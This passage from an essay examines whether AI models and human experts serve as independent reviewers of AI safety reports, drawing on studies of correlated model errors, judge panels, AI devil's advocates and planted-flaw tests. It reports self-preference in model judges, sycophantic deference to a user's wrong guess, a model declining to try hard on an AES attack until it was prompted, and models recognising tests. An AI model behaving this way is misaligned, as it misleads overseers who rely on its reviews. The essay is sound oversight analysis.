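When choosing someone to pair with the auditor, the chair should consider competence as well as difference, because false agreement also depends on how many flaws each checker misses. Someone who works very differently from the auditor may be worse at the job.

The auditor missed 10 per cent of flaws and the professor missed 5 per cent. Their errors had a correlation of 0.3, so they both missed the same 2.5 per cent of flaws. Suppose the chair replaces the professor with a consultant from another field, who misses 20 per cent of flaws but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the auditor's. The auditor and the consultant would both miss the same 3.2 per cent of flaws, and the chance of a flaw after two approvals would rise from 0.6 to 0.8 per cent.

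But the consultant could be less accurate than the professor and still be the better choice. If her errors were fully independent of the auditor's, she could miss almost 25 per cent of flaws, five times as many as the professor, without letting any more flaws get past both reviewers.

Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off for a manager choosing how to build two versions of a program. A second method that differs greatly from the best one may be so unreliable that using the best method twice is safer. But two inferior methods can also make a better pair than the two best. If two checkers each miss 5 per cent of flaws and their misses have a correlation of 0.5, about 2.6 per cent of flaws get past both. If each misses 10 per cent but the correlation is only 0.05, 1.45 per cent get past both.

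The chair can compare pairs without estimating any correlation, by giving every candidate the same planted flaws and counting those that both members of a pair miss. She would need many flaws, though. With 20, there would be a 90 per cent chance that none got past both the auditor and the professor if the two were independent. At a correlation of 0.3 the chance would still be 61 per cent, so she would learn little from a clean result. With 100 flaws, the chance would be 61 per cent if they were independent and 8 per cent at a correlation of 0.3, so the test would distinguish the two cases much better.

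The problem gets worse as the required reliability rises. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when lives depend on software and failures must be extremely rare, no experiment can justify assuming that separately written programs fail independently.

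## Whether different AI models make the same mistakes

Another company's AI model is the cheapest second reviewer the chair could find. The case for trusting it as an independent check has four steps:

1. The second model did not write the test code or the report.
2. Another developer built it.
3. Its mistakes are therefore unrelated to the first model's.
4. So when both models accept the report, the chance that both are wrong is the product of their separate chances of being wrong.

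If each model missed 10 per cent of fatal flaws, they would both miss only 1 per cent.

Having a different model check an answer helps. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models that checked answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had given each answer. Every checker was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the researchers allowed for how lenient each checker was. Asking one model the same question many times is a poor substitute for using a different model. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which students put hard science questions to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 fifty times each. Even when at least 80 per cent of the answers to a question agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48 per cent of the time.

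The second step is also true, and the fourth follows from the third by arithmetic, so the argument depends on whether different models' mistakes are unrelated.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Comparing two models' answers can reveal a mistake only if the answers differ, so it misses cases where both models give the same wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens among more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the three wrong options. On the other, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

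Two models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because exam writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and human candidates would also cluster on those. This explanation doesn't help the committee much, since both models would still miss the same flaw. Kim and colleagues also tried using one model's answers as the answer key. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because the key marked a wrong answer as right whenever it contained the same mistake.

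*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that the more accurate models are, the more their mistakes overlap. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions by chance, so raw agreement is a poor measure of how much their mistakes overlap. The researchers therefore devised a measure that removes the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its band.

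A pair of better models can still catch more flaws overall, even if their errors are more correlated, because each model misses fewer. But the second model may add less to the first. If two models each miss 20 per cent of flaws and their errors correlate at 0.2, the second catches 64 per cent of what the first misses. If their successors each miss 5 per cent but the correlation has risen to 0.5, the second catches less than half of what the first misses.

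Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 of the science questions. GPT-4.1 and the smallest Claude model were both wrong on 15 questions and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, about twice the number expected from how often each model picks each letter. The mid-sized Claude model gave a similar result. The largest shared 6 of 12 wrong answers with GPT-4.1, which could be due to chance. All four models were wrong on six questions, though Ding suspects the answer key is wrong on a few of them.

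### Panels of judges

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. The answer most of 100 people had given counted as correct. The nine models' votes were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and their majority was right 72 per cent of the time. The majority of a simulated panel with the same individual error rates but independent errors was right about 94 per cent of the time. On two similar sets of items, the real panel's majority trailed the simulated one's by 14 and 8 percentage points.

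The best single judge did about as well as the panel on the first set and better on the other two (84 against 78 per cent, and 91 against 89 per cent), but Kohli needed the answer key to know which judge was best. Ten human answers to each item were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes, roughly twice as many as the nine models' answers. This comparison somewhat favours people, because the answer key was their own most common answer.

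Instead of taking a majority vote, a committee can use a panel's disagreements to choose which items a person should check. On the first set, all nine judges gave the same answer to 319 of the 1,000 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. If a person checked the other 681 items and always got them right, only those 29 errors would remain, compared with 282 for the best judge working alone. If the person instead checked 681 of the best judge's answers at random, about 90 errors would remain. Disagreement between models is therefore a good guide to what a person should check, even when the models share many errors. However, unanimous answers were wrong much more often than they would have been if the judges had been independent (9 per cent compared with about 0.02 per cent).

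Kohli's judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are now old. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*) compared three newer judges (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) with two "decision models", which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. Despite this difference in design, the two kinds of model often made the same mistakes. The researchers checked how the three judges had rated the items behind 84 of the most confident errors made by one decision model, Jev. The judges repeated Jev's error in 96 per cent of cases, compared with about 50 per cent expected if their errors were independent. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the figure was 86.5 per cent, compared with 48 per cent expected.

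Those figures overstate the usual overlap, because they cover only Jev's confident errors. Human raters had disagreed about most of those items, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable ratings. But the judges still repeated Jev's errors more often than expected when all of them were counted, by 9 to 34 percentage points depending on the dataset. More expensive models from the same three developers gave similar results, and pooling several judges' verdicts did not significantly improve on the most accurate judge. Rao and Callison-Burch did not test any developer's top model.

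### Choosing a critic from another family

The chair may gain only a little independence by picking a model from a different family. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured error correlations among 15 models from nine families. Kohli, and separately Gorbett and colleagues, also compared pairs within and across families. All three studies found slightly lower correlations across families than within them.

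| Study and task | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Chen, mixed questions | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims, first method | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true or false claims, second method | 0.42 | 0.35 |

In each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the panel's worth fell from 2.2 independent votes to 1.9. Kim and colleagues found that two models from the same developer gave the same wrong answer more often, by 2 percentage points on one leaderboard and nearly 7 on the other.

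Gorbett and colleagues also measured false agreement, where two models accept the same false claim. This matters more to a committee than correlation does. They studied 15 models from five families and trained simple classifiers, called probes, to tell from a model's internal activity whether it treated a claim as true. With one kind of probe, the rate of false agreement was 9.8 per cent for pairs from the same family and 8.9 per cent for pairs from different families. With the other kind, the rates were 8.4 and 8.9 per cent. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of pair mattered far more than whether the models shared a family.

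Changing model family made so little difference partly because the probes were not very accurate. Each probe of the first kind accepted about a fifth of false claims, so two of them would both have accepted about 5 per cent even if their errors had been independent. Correlation added only another 4 or 5 percentage points. It matters more with better checkers, such as the auditor who misses 10 per cent of flaws and the professor who misses 5 per cent. Lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut the share of flaws they both miss from 2.9 to 2.2 per cent.

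### Why models share mistakes

Shared training text is one likely cause, and similar fine-tuning may be another. Goel and colleagues found a stronger link between accuracy and overlapping mistakes in models fine-tuned to follow instructions. They also found that replacing the transformer with another architecture might not weaken that link. The Decider also had a more direct link to the judges. It is a fine-tuned version of a model called Qwen, and its training code uses labels from an OpenAI model closely related to one of the three judges that repeated its errors.

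Hard cases are another likely cause of shared errors, as they were for Knight and Leveson's student programmers, but the evidence is mixed. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more overlap on harder questions. Kohli grouped items by how much the 100 people had disagreed about them, and found that this explained only 7 per cent of the panel's shortfall on the first set. However, the items people disagree about may not be the ones that are hard for models. On items where at least 80 per cent of people gave the same answer, the nine judges were still worth only 2.7 votes. Those items seem to have been easy for people, yet the models still made the same errors on them. If safety reports contain flaws that are easy for people to spot but hard for models, a person could catch some that no panel of models would.

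The models may also share a mistake because they received the same incomplete instructions. On six of the seven datasets that used rating scales, Jev and the three judges all gave lower average ratings than the human raters. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the human raters followed conventions missing from the models' instructions, though they can't rule out shared training or a tendency to avoid top marks. The chair could easily leave out a convention too. If she sends two models a brief that doesn't say whether a crashed run can count as a pass, both may count it as one.

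Changing the prompt will not necessarily make the models' errors less alike. Kohli tried a reworded prompt and a different order of labels, and neither changed the result much. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46.

### When mixing models helps

The best evidence for mixing models comes from forecasting. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, had five models forecast the answers to 113 yes-or-no questions about world events. They then tested every possible team of five forecasts with no more than three from any one model. The best team used four different models. Grok 4 ranked third by itself, but leaving it out hurt the team's performance more than leaving out any other model. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made such similar forecasts that leaving out either one barely affected the team's performance.

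The researchers, who work for a company that builds forecasting systems, chose the best team using the same questions they scored it on, which exaggerates its advantage. They also measured diversity by how far apart the models' forecasts were, and forecasts can be far apart simply because one of them is bad. That is unlikely to explain Grok 4's value, because the team scored worse without it. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026), a study of 15 models on 254 prediction-market questions, defines diversity as weakly correlated errors rather than spread.

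Another advantage of forecasts over approvals is that they can be averaged. Suppose one model gives an event a 60 per cent chance, another gives it 90 per cent, and it happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.01, which average 0.085, but the average forecast of 75 per cent has a squared error of only about 0.063. When forecasts differ, their average always has a lower squared error than the individual forecasts have on average, though not necessarily lower than the best one. Instead of asking for approval, the chair could ask each model for the probability that the report contains a fatal flaw, which would at least show whether either model was uncertain.

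Mixed panels can also be more accurate on questions with a right answer, provided their members are about equally good. Chen formed every group of three from the 15 models. On harder questions, a majority vote was on average 10 percentage points less accurate than the group's best member, because two weak models can outvote a strong one. Among six models of similar accuracy, however, three different models were about 2.7 points more accurate than three answers from the best one. On mathematics the gain was 2.0 points, which could be chance. Weak models can't outvote a strong one if a committee investigates every objection instead of voting.

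### From short questions to long reports

Most of these studies used short multiple-choice questions, whereas a critic of a safety report must find the flaw without a list of options.

In a larger test by Chen of 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, every model failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems that had no answer options. On multiple-choice science questions, 52 models never all failed on the same question in 130 attempts, perhaps because at least one of so many models is likely to guess right. When Chen removed the options from 79 of the science questions, every model failed on 10 of them. A panel of five AI judges graded those written answers, so shared errors among the judges could have affected the count. Even so, multiple-choice tests probably understate how often every model misses the same question.

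The experiment closest to reviewing a long report is in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), which used 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. According to the logs, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, and each contained five planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote them found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by that model and one by another developer's model found 56.7 per cent. Reviews by different models also overlapped less. When the same model did both reviews, 52 per cent of the errors found by at least one review were found by both, compared with 37 to 46 per cent when different models did them.

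This is fairly good evidence that a second model can help, but the gain may come from the second model's ability rather than its independence. The mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, and a cheap outside model did no better than the original model. Claude had not made the planted errors itself, so the experiment may understate the value of an outside reviewer for catching Claude's own mistakes. Even the mixed pair missed 43 per cent of the errors.

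*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) also suggests that ability matters. It compares how well a model's own uncertainty and signals from a second model identify the first model's wrong answers. The second model's best signal worked better when that model was much more accurate than the first, but the first model's own uncertainty worked better when the two were about equally accurate. Most of the models were small, so the result may not hold for large ones. Still, it suggests that the chair should look first for a critic at least as capable as the model that helped write the report, and only then for one from another family.

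### How contradictions reveal shared errors

Measuring how often two models share errors usually requires an answer key, and nobody has one for a new safety report. Gorbett and colleagues propose a test that finds some shared errors without one:

1. Write each claim together with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two is true. For example, "every run counted as a pass had finished" and "at least one run counted as a pass had not finished".
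2. Ask each model about each claim separately.
3. Count the pairs in which both models accept both claims. Each model must then have accepted a false claim, and it is the same one, because each pair contains only one.
4. Divide by the number of pairs. The result is a minimum for how often the two models accept the same false claim.

The researchers give the example of two claims, that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. A model that accepts both has contradicted itself, and we can see this without knowing which number is larger. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both also accept the true claim. Checking for contradictions reveals those 6 shared errors but misses the other 4.

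The test misses cases where a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. That model is wrong but consistent, so the test can't distinguish it from a model that is right. If both models do this on the same pair, they share an error but neither contradicts itself. The test also misses pairs where only one of them contradicts itself.

A better way of counting contradictions can't remove this limit. When both models accept one claim in a pair and reject the other, they may be both right or both wrong, depending on which claim is true. Distinguishing a correct agreement from a shared error therefore requires outside knowledge of which claim is true.

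How much the test catches depends on the checkers. After adjusting for the models' tendency to say yes, Gorbett and colleagues found that the test caught between 30 and 78 per cent of shared errors in the models' own answers, depending on the dataset. Probes trained on both claims of each pair seldom contradicted themselves, and in one dataset the test caught only about 5 per cent of their shared errors. A high count is therefore a good reason to distrust a pair of critics, but a low count may only mean that they are consistently wrong. The claims also need careful wording. "The model is safe" and "the model is dangerous" would not work as a pair, because a model could be safe for some uses and dangerous for others.

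To find the errors that the test misses, someone has to check claims that both models accepted. Gorbett and colleagues found that it helps to start with the claims about which the probes were least confident. In one comparison, 23 per cent of the least confident tenth were false, compared with 10 per cent of all the claims that both models accepted. Ranking claims this way requires access to the models' internal activity, which the chair is unlikely to have for a rival company's model. She can still have someone take a random sample of the accepted claims and check it against the raw logs.

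## AI models in the role of critic

The models on Kohli's panel gave verdicts, and a chair can only decide how far to trust a verdict. A model can also write objections that someone can check. If it objects that 40 of the runs in the pass column have no final output, for instance, someone can look at the logs. Its blind spots matter mainly when it finds nothing wrong. The chair therefore needs to know whether a committee decides better with a model arguing against it, and how often the model would notice a serious flaw.

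### AI advocates in human groups

*Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment in which 350 people, recruited online and put in 120 groups of two or three, predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Each person made a prediction alone, saw the prediction of a statistical model called RiskComp, discussed the case with their group and predicted again. The majority's final prediction counted as the group's.

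In most groups, a devil's advocate running on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 joined the discussion. It argued against either RiskComp's prediction or the view most members had started with, and it either posted three short criticisms at the outset or replied to people as they talked. Of these four versions, only the one that replied to people and argued against RiskComp made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no advocate (p = 0.047, against the usual threshold of 0.05). With four versions tested, the chance that at least one would get under the threshold by luck could be as high as 19 per cent.

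The researchers deliberately built a weakness into RiskComp by training it without data on Black defendants who had few earlier offences. It was right about 37.5 per cent of these defendants and 62.5 per cent of all others. The successful advocate helped mainly with the others, although a good critic would have helped most with the group left out of the training data. Chiang and colleagues suggest that this may be because they told the advocate only what RiskComp predicted, and nothing about the training data. The release committee would put a model in the same position by giving it the safety report without the logs.

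Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, studied whether an AI devil's advocate helps a junior member who faces pressure from seniors. They put 48 Korean participants in 12 groups, each with three seniors and one junior, and told everyone that the seniors would decide whether the junior received a quarter of the full payment. The instructions gave the seniors reasons to prefer stability and the junior reasons to prefer a more ambitious option. Each group made two business decisions by text chat, and during one of them GPT-4o posted a counterargument after about every eight messages.

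People were more satisfied with their decisions when they had the AI advocate (5.9 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.3 without it). The juniors' rating of how safe they felt rose from 3.7 to 4.1, which could easily be chance with only 12 juniors. One junior said afterwards, "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion." Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the decisions were better, and satisfaction is a poor guide to decision quality. In the 1986 strategy experiment, the consensus groups were the most satisfied and made the worst recommendations. In the RiskComp experiment, people whose advocate improved their accuracy rated their own performance lowest.

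The largest of the three experiments did have a right answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, gave 138 groups of three a hidden profile in which they had to choose one of three candidates for a university post. In two-thirds of the groups GPT-5 followed the chat and, after new messages, scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help:

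- a summary of the discussion
- a nudge to a member who had said little
- a devil's advocate message, which scored highly when people agreed quickly without exploring alternatives

It sent the best one if the score was above 70. Some groups shared one GPT-5 assistant, while in others each member had a private one. GPT-5 did not have the candidates' ratings, so it could not simply give the right answer.

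Without AI, all three members voted for the best candidate in 15 of 46 groups (33 per cent), compared with 26 of 46 groups with a shared assistant and 26 of 46 with private assistants (57 per cent each). It is unknown how much of this large gain came from the devil's advocate, because no group had the advocate without the summaries and nudges. Groups with AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously at all. Some of the gain may therefore have come from groups where two members already had the right answer and the third switched to agree with them.

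Groups with a shared assistant did mention more of the private facts about the best candidate, 2.3 on average compared with 1.7 without AI. This is encouraging for the release committee, because a model that has never seen the logs could still prompt the engineer to say what he remembers. But the members of each group started with facts that pointed to different candidates, so they already had some disagreement. A committee whose members all favour release would be a harder test.

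### Whether people discount a model's objections

Chiang and colleagues hoped that a model could offer "genuine opposing viewpoints" without anyone in the group having to risk dissenting. A model has no career to worry about and needs no protection from reprisals. But the researchers told it which side to argue, which made it an assigned critic, so the group could learn nothing from the mere fact that it objected. In Nemeth's 2001 experiment, even advocates who believed their case seemed to lose their effect when they were officially asked to argue it. There is no obvious reason why a model under instructions should do better, and it might also cause bolstering, where people think up more reasons for their original view.

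People in these experiments sometimes ignored the AI advocate. In the RiskComp experiment, most people answered its questions, and one called them interesting. But when it repeated itself, someone wrote "Let the devil dance by its own", and others made fun of it for asking about facts that nobody had. A senior in the experiment by Lee and colleagues found the counterarguments useful at first but later "tended to ignore" them, even though that system had a component to prevent repetition.

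These complaints are mostly about dull or irrelevant objections, which better models may make less often. The problem would be harder to fix if people discounted a model's objections because it was only playing a part. To measure that effect, researchers would have to show people the same objections, attributed variously to a sincere colleague, a colleague assigned to dissent, or a model. None of the three experiments did this.

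The chair can avoid part of the problem by asking the model for the probability that the report contains a fatal flaw, and for the evidence, instead of ordering it to disagree. An objection then means more because the model could have approved the report, but its answer could also be skewed toward what she wants to hear.

### Sycophancy and self-preference

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Fine-tuning on human ratings can produce it, because raters often prefer answers that agree with them. A sycophantic critic may approve a report because the chair mentioned that she hopes for a release this week, or list ten flaws because she asked for ten, even if the report has fewer.

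Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company gave only to selected partners, describes a test of something close to sycophancy. The testers invented concepts, then asked whether each one exists and, in a separate question, how people typically apply it. A model fails if it says the concept does not exist but answers the second question as if it did. Mythos Preview was the most consistent of the models compared.

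Mythos Preview still deferred to users at times. In one coding task, the user had guessed wrongly why something was failing. The model had already seen that a configuration file contained the wrong file name, but it kept checking whether a file would "sync", following the user's guess. A chair who asks "How should we explain the low risk to customers?" could lead a model to make the same mistake, because she has presented the low risk as a fact.

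Self-preference is a judge model's tendency to rate its own output, or that of similar models, too highly. It matters whenever a company uses its own model as a critic, as when Claude reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, the company's periodic published assessment of catastrophic risks from its models. To measure self-preference, Anthropic had several Claude models score records of an AI agent's work for safety. Some records included unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user. The testers told the judge in some cases that Claude had done the work and in others that another company's model had, then compared the scores.

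Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, favoured work it believed was Claude's. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured such work by less than 0.2 points out of ten, and an earlier version of Mythos Preview by less than 0.1, which was not significantly different from zero. Progress was uneven, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed noticeable favouritism in three of four versions of the test.

This is good evidence that the best of these judges are hardly affected by the name on the work. But one small model produced all the records, so the test could not show whether a judge favours work that resembles its own. Anthropic has some evidence on that from a larger audit, in which one model tested another in about 1,150 scenarios and then graded its behaviour. The company audited Mythos Preview twice, once with Opus 4.6 as investigator and judge, and once with Mythos Preview investigating and judging itself.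 There was no measure on which one judge rated Mythos Preview significantly worse than an earlier model and the other rated it significantly better.

That is a weak test, because a judge can favour itself without reversing a ranking, and both judges were Claude models that might share a bias. A separate audit that averaged scores from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models is more reassuring, because an earlier version of Mythos Preview still ranked at or near the top on measures that included sycophancy.

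Some work by AI models falls short of what an employer would accept. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judges the results as it would judge a person's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for an employee.

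A model may miss such shortcomings when it reviews its own work, because it aims to produce what it would rate highly. Its work will therefore tend to meet its own standards even where those standards are wrong. Removing the author's name from a safety report would stop a judge from favouring particular authors, but it would not help if the judge rates thin analysis highly.

### The attack on HAWK

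The best evidence that a model can find what experts have missed comes from cryptography. HAWK was a digital signature scheme, a method for proving that a message or website is authentic. Its designers hoped it would become an American standard for a world with quantum computers, and it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK that the model Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The researcher who worked with the model knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly helped it organise its work.

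HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. An attacker has to work out how to turn one lattice into another, which is very hard. Earlier researchers had proved that efficiently finding a certain kind of symmetry would make an attack possible, but they had not settled whether this could be done for HAWK's lattice. Mythos Preview found such a symmetry. For the smallest version of HAWK, the expected number of steps needed to recover a secret key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remained impractical to break, but they would have needed keys twice as long to be as secure as promised, and HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency.

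Anthropic sells AI models and had an interest in making one look impressive. That did not matter much, because the attack on the smallest version of HAWK runs in a few hours and anyone can check whether it recovers the key. HAWK's designers confirmed the attack and withdrew their scheme the day after Anthropic published it, according to The Hacker News (2026).

In *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green points out that the attack needed no fundamentally new mathematics. The model had applied known tools more thoroughly than anyone before it. This is encouraging for reviews of safety reports. The fatal flaw in a report may also be one that any competent person would recognise once they looked in the right place, and a model can keep looking for much longer than a busy committee member.

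The HAWK result took several agents sixty hours of work, so it is no evidence that a request taking a few minutes would also work. Anthropic also chose its strongest attacks to publish, so we can't tell from them how often the model misses a real weakness.

A second result shows that a model can fail to find a flaw because it has not tried hard, which a committee could mistake for evidence that a plan is sound. Anthropic asked Claude to improve on the best attacks on shortened versions of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. At first Claude would not seriously try, and wrote that it had found nothing because "there's nothing easy to find". After a few prompts telling it to look for something new and difficult, it found an attack on a seven-round version (the full cipher has ten) that was 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best.

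The AES attack would still take far too long to run, so people had to check the reasoning behind it. Claude found the attack in about a week, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. Green warns that models can produce real results but are "much better at producing results that look real but are misleading". A model critic can therefore send a committee more plausible objections than its staff can check. The chair should ask for each objection in a form that someone can test quickly, such as a list of run numbers or a short script that recounts the passes.

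### A fresh session, another model or a debate

The easiest way to get a second opinion is to open a new session with the same model. The new session won't include the earlier conversation or any hints in it about what the user hopes to hear, but the model will have the same parameters and many of the same blind spots. A second attempt can still succeed by taking a different approach. In the work on HAWK, one agent running Mythos Preview rejected the key idea as infeasible, and another agent running the same model made it work.

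A different model usually makes a more useful critic than the model that wrote the material, if it is capable enough. In Song's experiment, adding an outside model's review caught more errors than having the model that wrote the material review it twice. But a critic's ability can matter more than whether it is a different model. When Anthropic audited Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview was far better than the older Opus 4.6 at drawing out worrying behaviour, even though it was investigating itself. A fresh session with a very strong model may therefore be a better critic than a weak model from another company.

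In a debate, one model attacks the report, another defends it, and a judge decides who is right. *DEBATE* (2024) tested a related method for grading text, in which one model had to criticise the others' arguments. The method did substantially better than earlier ones on two standard tests, and its performance depended on the length of the debate and each model's persona. Those models are now old, and grading short texts is much easier than finding a missing batch of test runs.

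A debate can't reveal a flaw that neither side notices. If the attacker notices 60 per cent of fatal flaws and the judge upholds 80 per cent of sound objections, the committee will hear about only 48 per cent of the flaws. It would hear about all 60 per cent if the attacker's objections went straight to the staff. But a debate can reduce false alarms. In the earlier example, only one of 40 objections was sound, and there was time to check half of them. If a debate removed 90 per cent of the false objections and had a 10 per cent chance of removing the sound one, about five would remain, and the chance of finding the flaw would rise from 50 to 90 per cent.

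These rates are invented. The benefit disappears if the judge shares the defender's blind spot, because the judge will then dismiss the objection the committee needs. On current evidence, the chair should first pay for a thorough review by a strong model from another developer. A debate is worth adding if that review produces more objections than people can check.

### Testing a critic with planted flaws

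The chair can compare these options by planting flaws in copies of a document and seeing which ones each critic finds. Models are much easier to test in this way than people. A professor who has read three copies of a report will start comparing them, but a model can read a hundred, each in a fresh session with no memory of the others. A test could run as follows:

1. Take sections of earlier safety reports that people have checked carefully, and make 100 copies.
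2. Plant one serious flaw in each of 50 copies, such as a deleted batch of failures or a crashed run in the pass column. Leave the other 50 alone.
3. Give the critic each copy in a new session, with the same request and the same supporting files that it would get in a real review.
4. Count a catch only if the critic names the planted flaw. A remark that "testing may have been incomplete" does not count.
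5. Count a false alarm whenever the critic claims to have found a fatal flaw in a sound copy, after checking that the claim is wrong. The original authors may have missed something.

The sound copies are essential because without them, a critic that objects to everything would look excellent. The table compares three imaginary critics, for a chair who thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a fatal flaw and has no time to check any objection.

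| Critic | Flawed copies it objects to | Sound copies it objects to | Chance of a flaw if it approves | Chance of a flaw if it objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 90% | 80% | 11% | 22% |
| Selective | 60% | 10% | 10% | 60% |
| Flattering | 10% | 2% | 19% | 56% |

The eager critic objects to the largest share of flawed copies, but the selective critic's approvals and objections are both more informative. The eager critic may not detect more flaws, either. If it makes baseless objections to flawed copies as often as to sound ones, it would object to 80 per cent of the flawed copies even if it detected no flaws. It needs to detect the planted flaw only half the time to reach 90 per cent, while the selective critic must detect it about 56 per cent of the time to reach its own, lower rate. A catch should therefore count only if the critic names the flaw.

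Testing a critic on even 50 flawed copies gives only a rough estimate of how often it catches the flaw. If it names the flaw in 30, its true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46 to 72 per cent. That range is narrow enough to reject a critic that merely flatters, but too wide to choose between two good ones.

The chair could use the same copies to test for sycophancy and self-preference. To test for sycophancy, she could mention in the request that the company is keen to release this week, and see whether the critic catches fewer flaws. To test for self-preference, she could change the name of the model that supposedly helped to write the report, as Anthropic did with its records of agents' work. If the catch rate falls in either case, she should leave that information out of the real request.

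A model may also recognise that it is being tested and work harder than usual. When outside testers asked an early version of Mythos Preview to tell records of real use from imitations made for testing, it was right 78 per cent of the time. Planted flaws should therefore look like mistakes that people make. The best ones are real errors in earlier reports that the writers missed and that came to light later. The corrections must never have been public, or the critic might have read them in training.

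## Human critics who work from model outputs

Planting flaws in a report tests how well a model reviews it alone. The chair may also send the report to a person, such as the professor of computer security, and count her opinion as separate from any model's. But the professor is busy, and she might ask a model whether the report is sound before opening it, read a summary instead of the whole report, or write up her objections with the same model that helped the staff. She could then repeat the model's mistakes while believing the review is her own work.

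Many academic reviewers already use models. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) estimates that a model had substantially changed about 27 per cent of the reviews at a recent edition of ICLR, a large machine learning conference.

### Seeing the model's verdict first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on anchoring in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

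Part of that gap exists because correct suggestions helped. Few hospitals would also buy a product that was wrong in 12 of 40 cases. But wrong advice can be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were unaided.

Experts who see an AI's estimate often move only partway towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathologists moved from their own estimates towards an AI's, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The average was 0.51, and pathologists moved towards the AI's estimate whether the advice would improve their own or make it worse. Suppose the professor would put the chance of a fatal flaw at 20 per cent, but first sees a model's estimate of 4 per cent and moves halfway, to 12.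 If the chair then averages the professor's estimate with the model's, she gets 8 per cent. Two independent estimates would have averaged 12 per cent, so she has unknowingly given the model three-quarters of the weight.

In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists became less accurate after AI assistance in only 32 of 5,264 observations, or 0.6 per cent. But the model was wrong in only 120 observations, and in 12 of those, or 10 per cent, the pathologist's loss of accuracy met the trial's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. The 10 per cent matters more to a committee, which needs a human critic mainly for the cases the model gets wrong.

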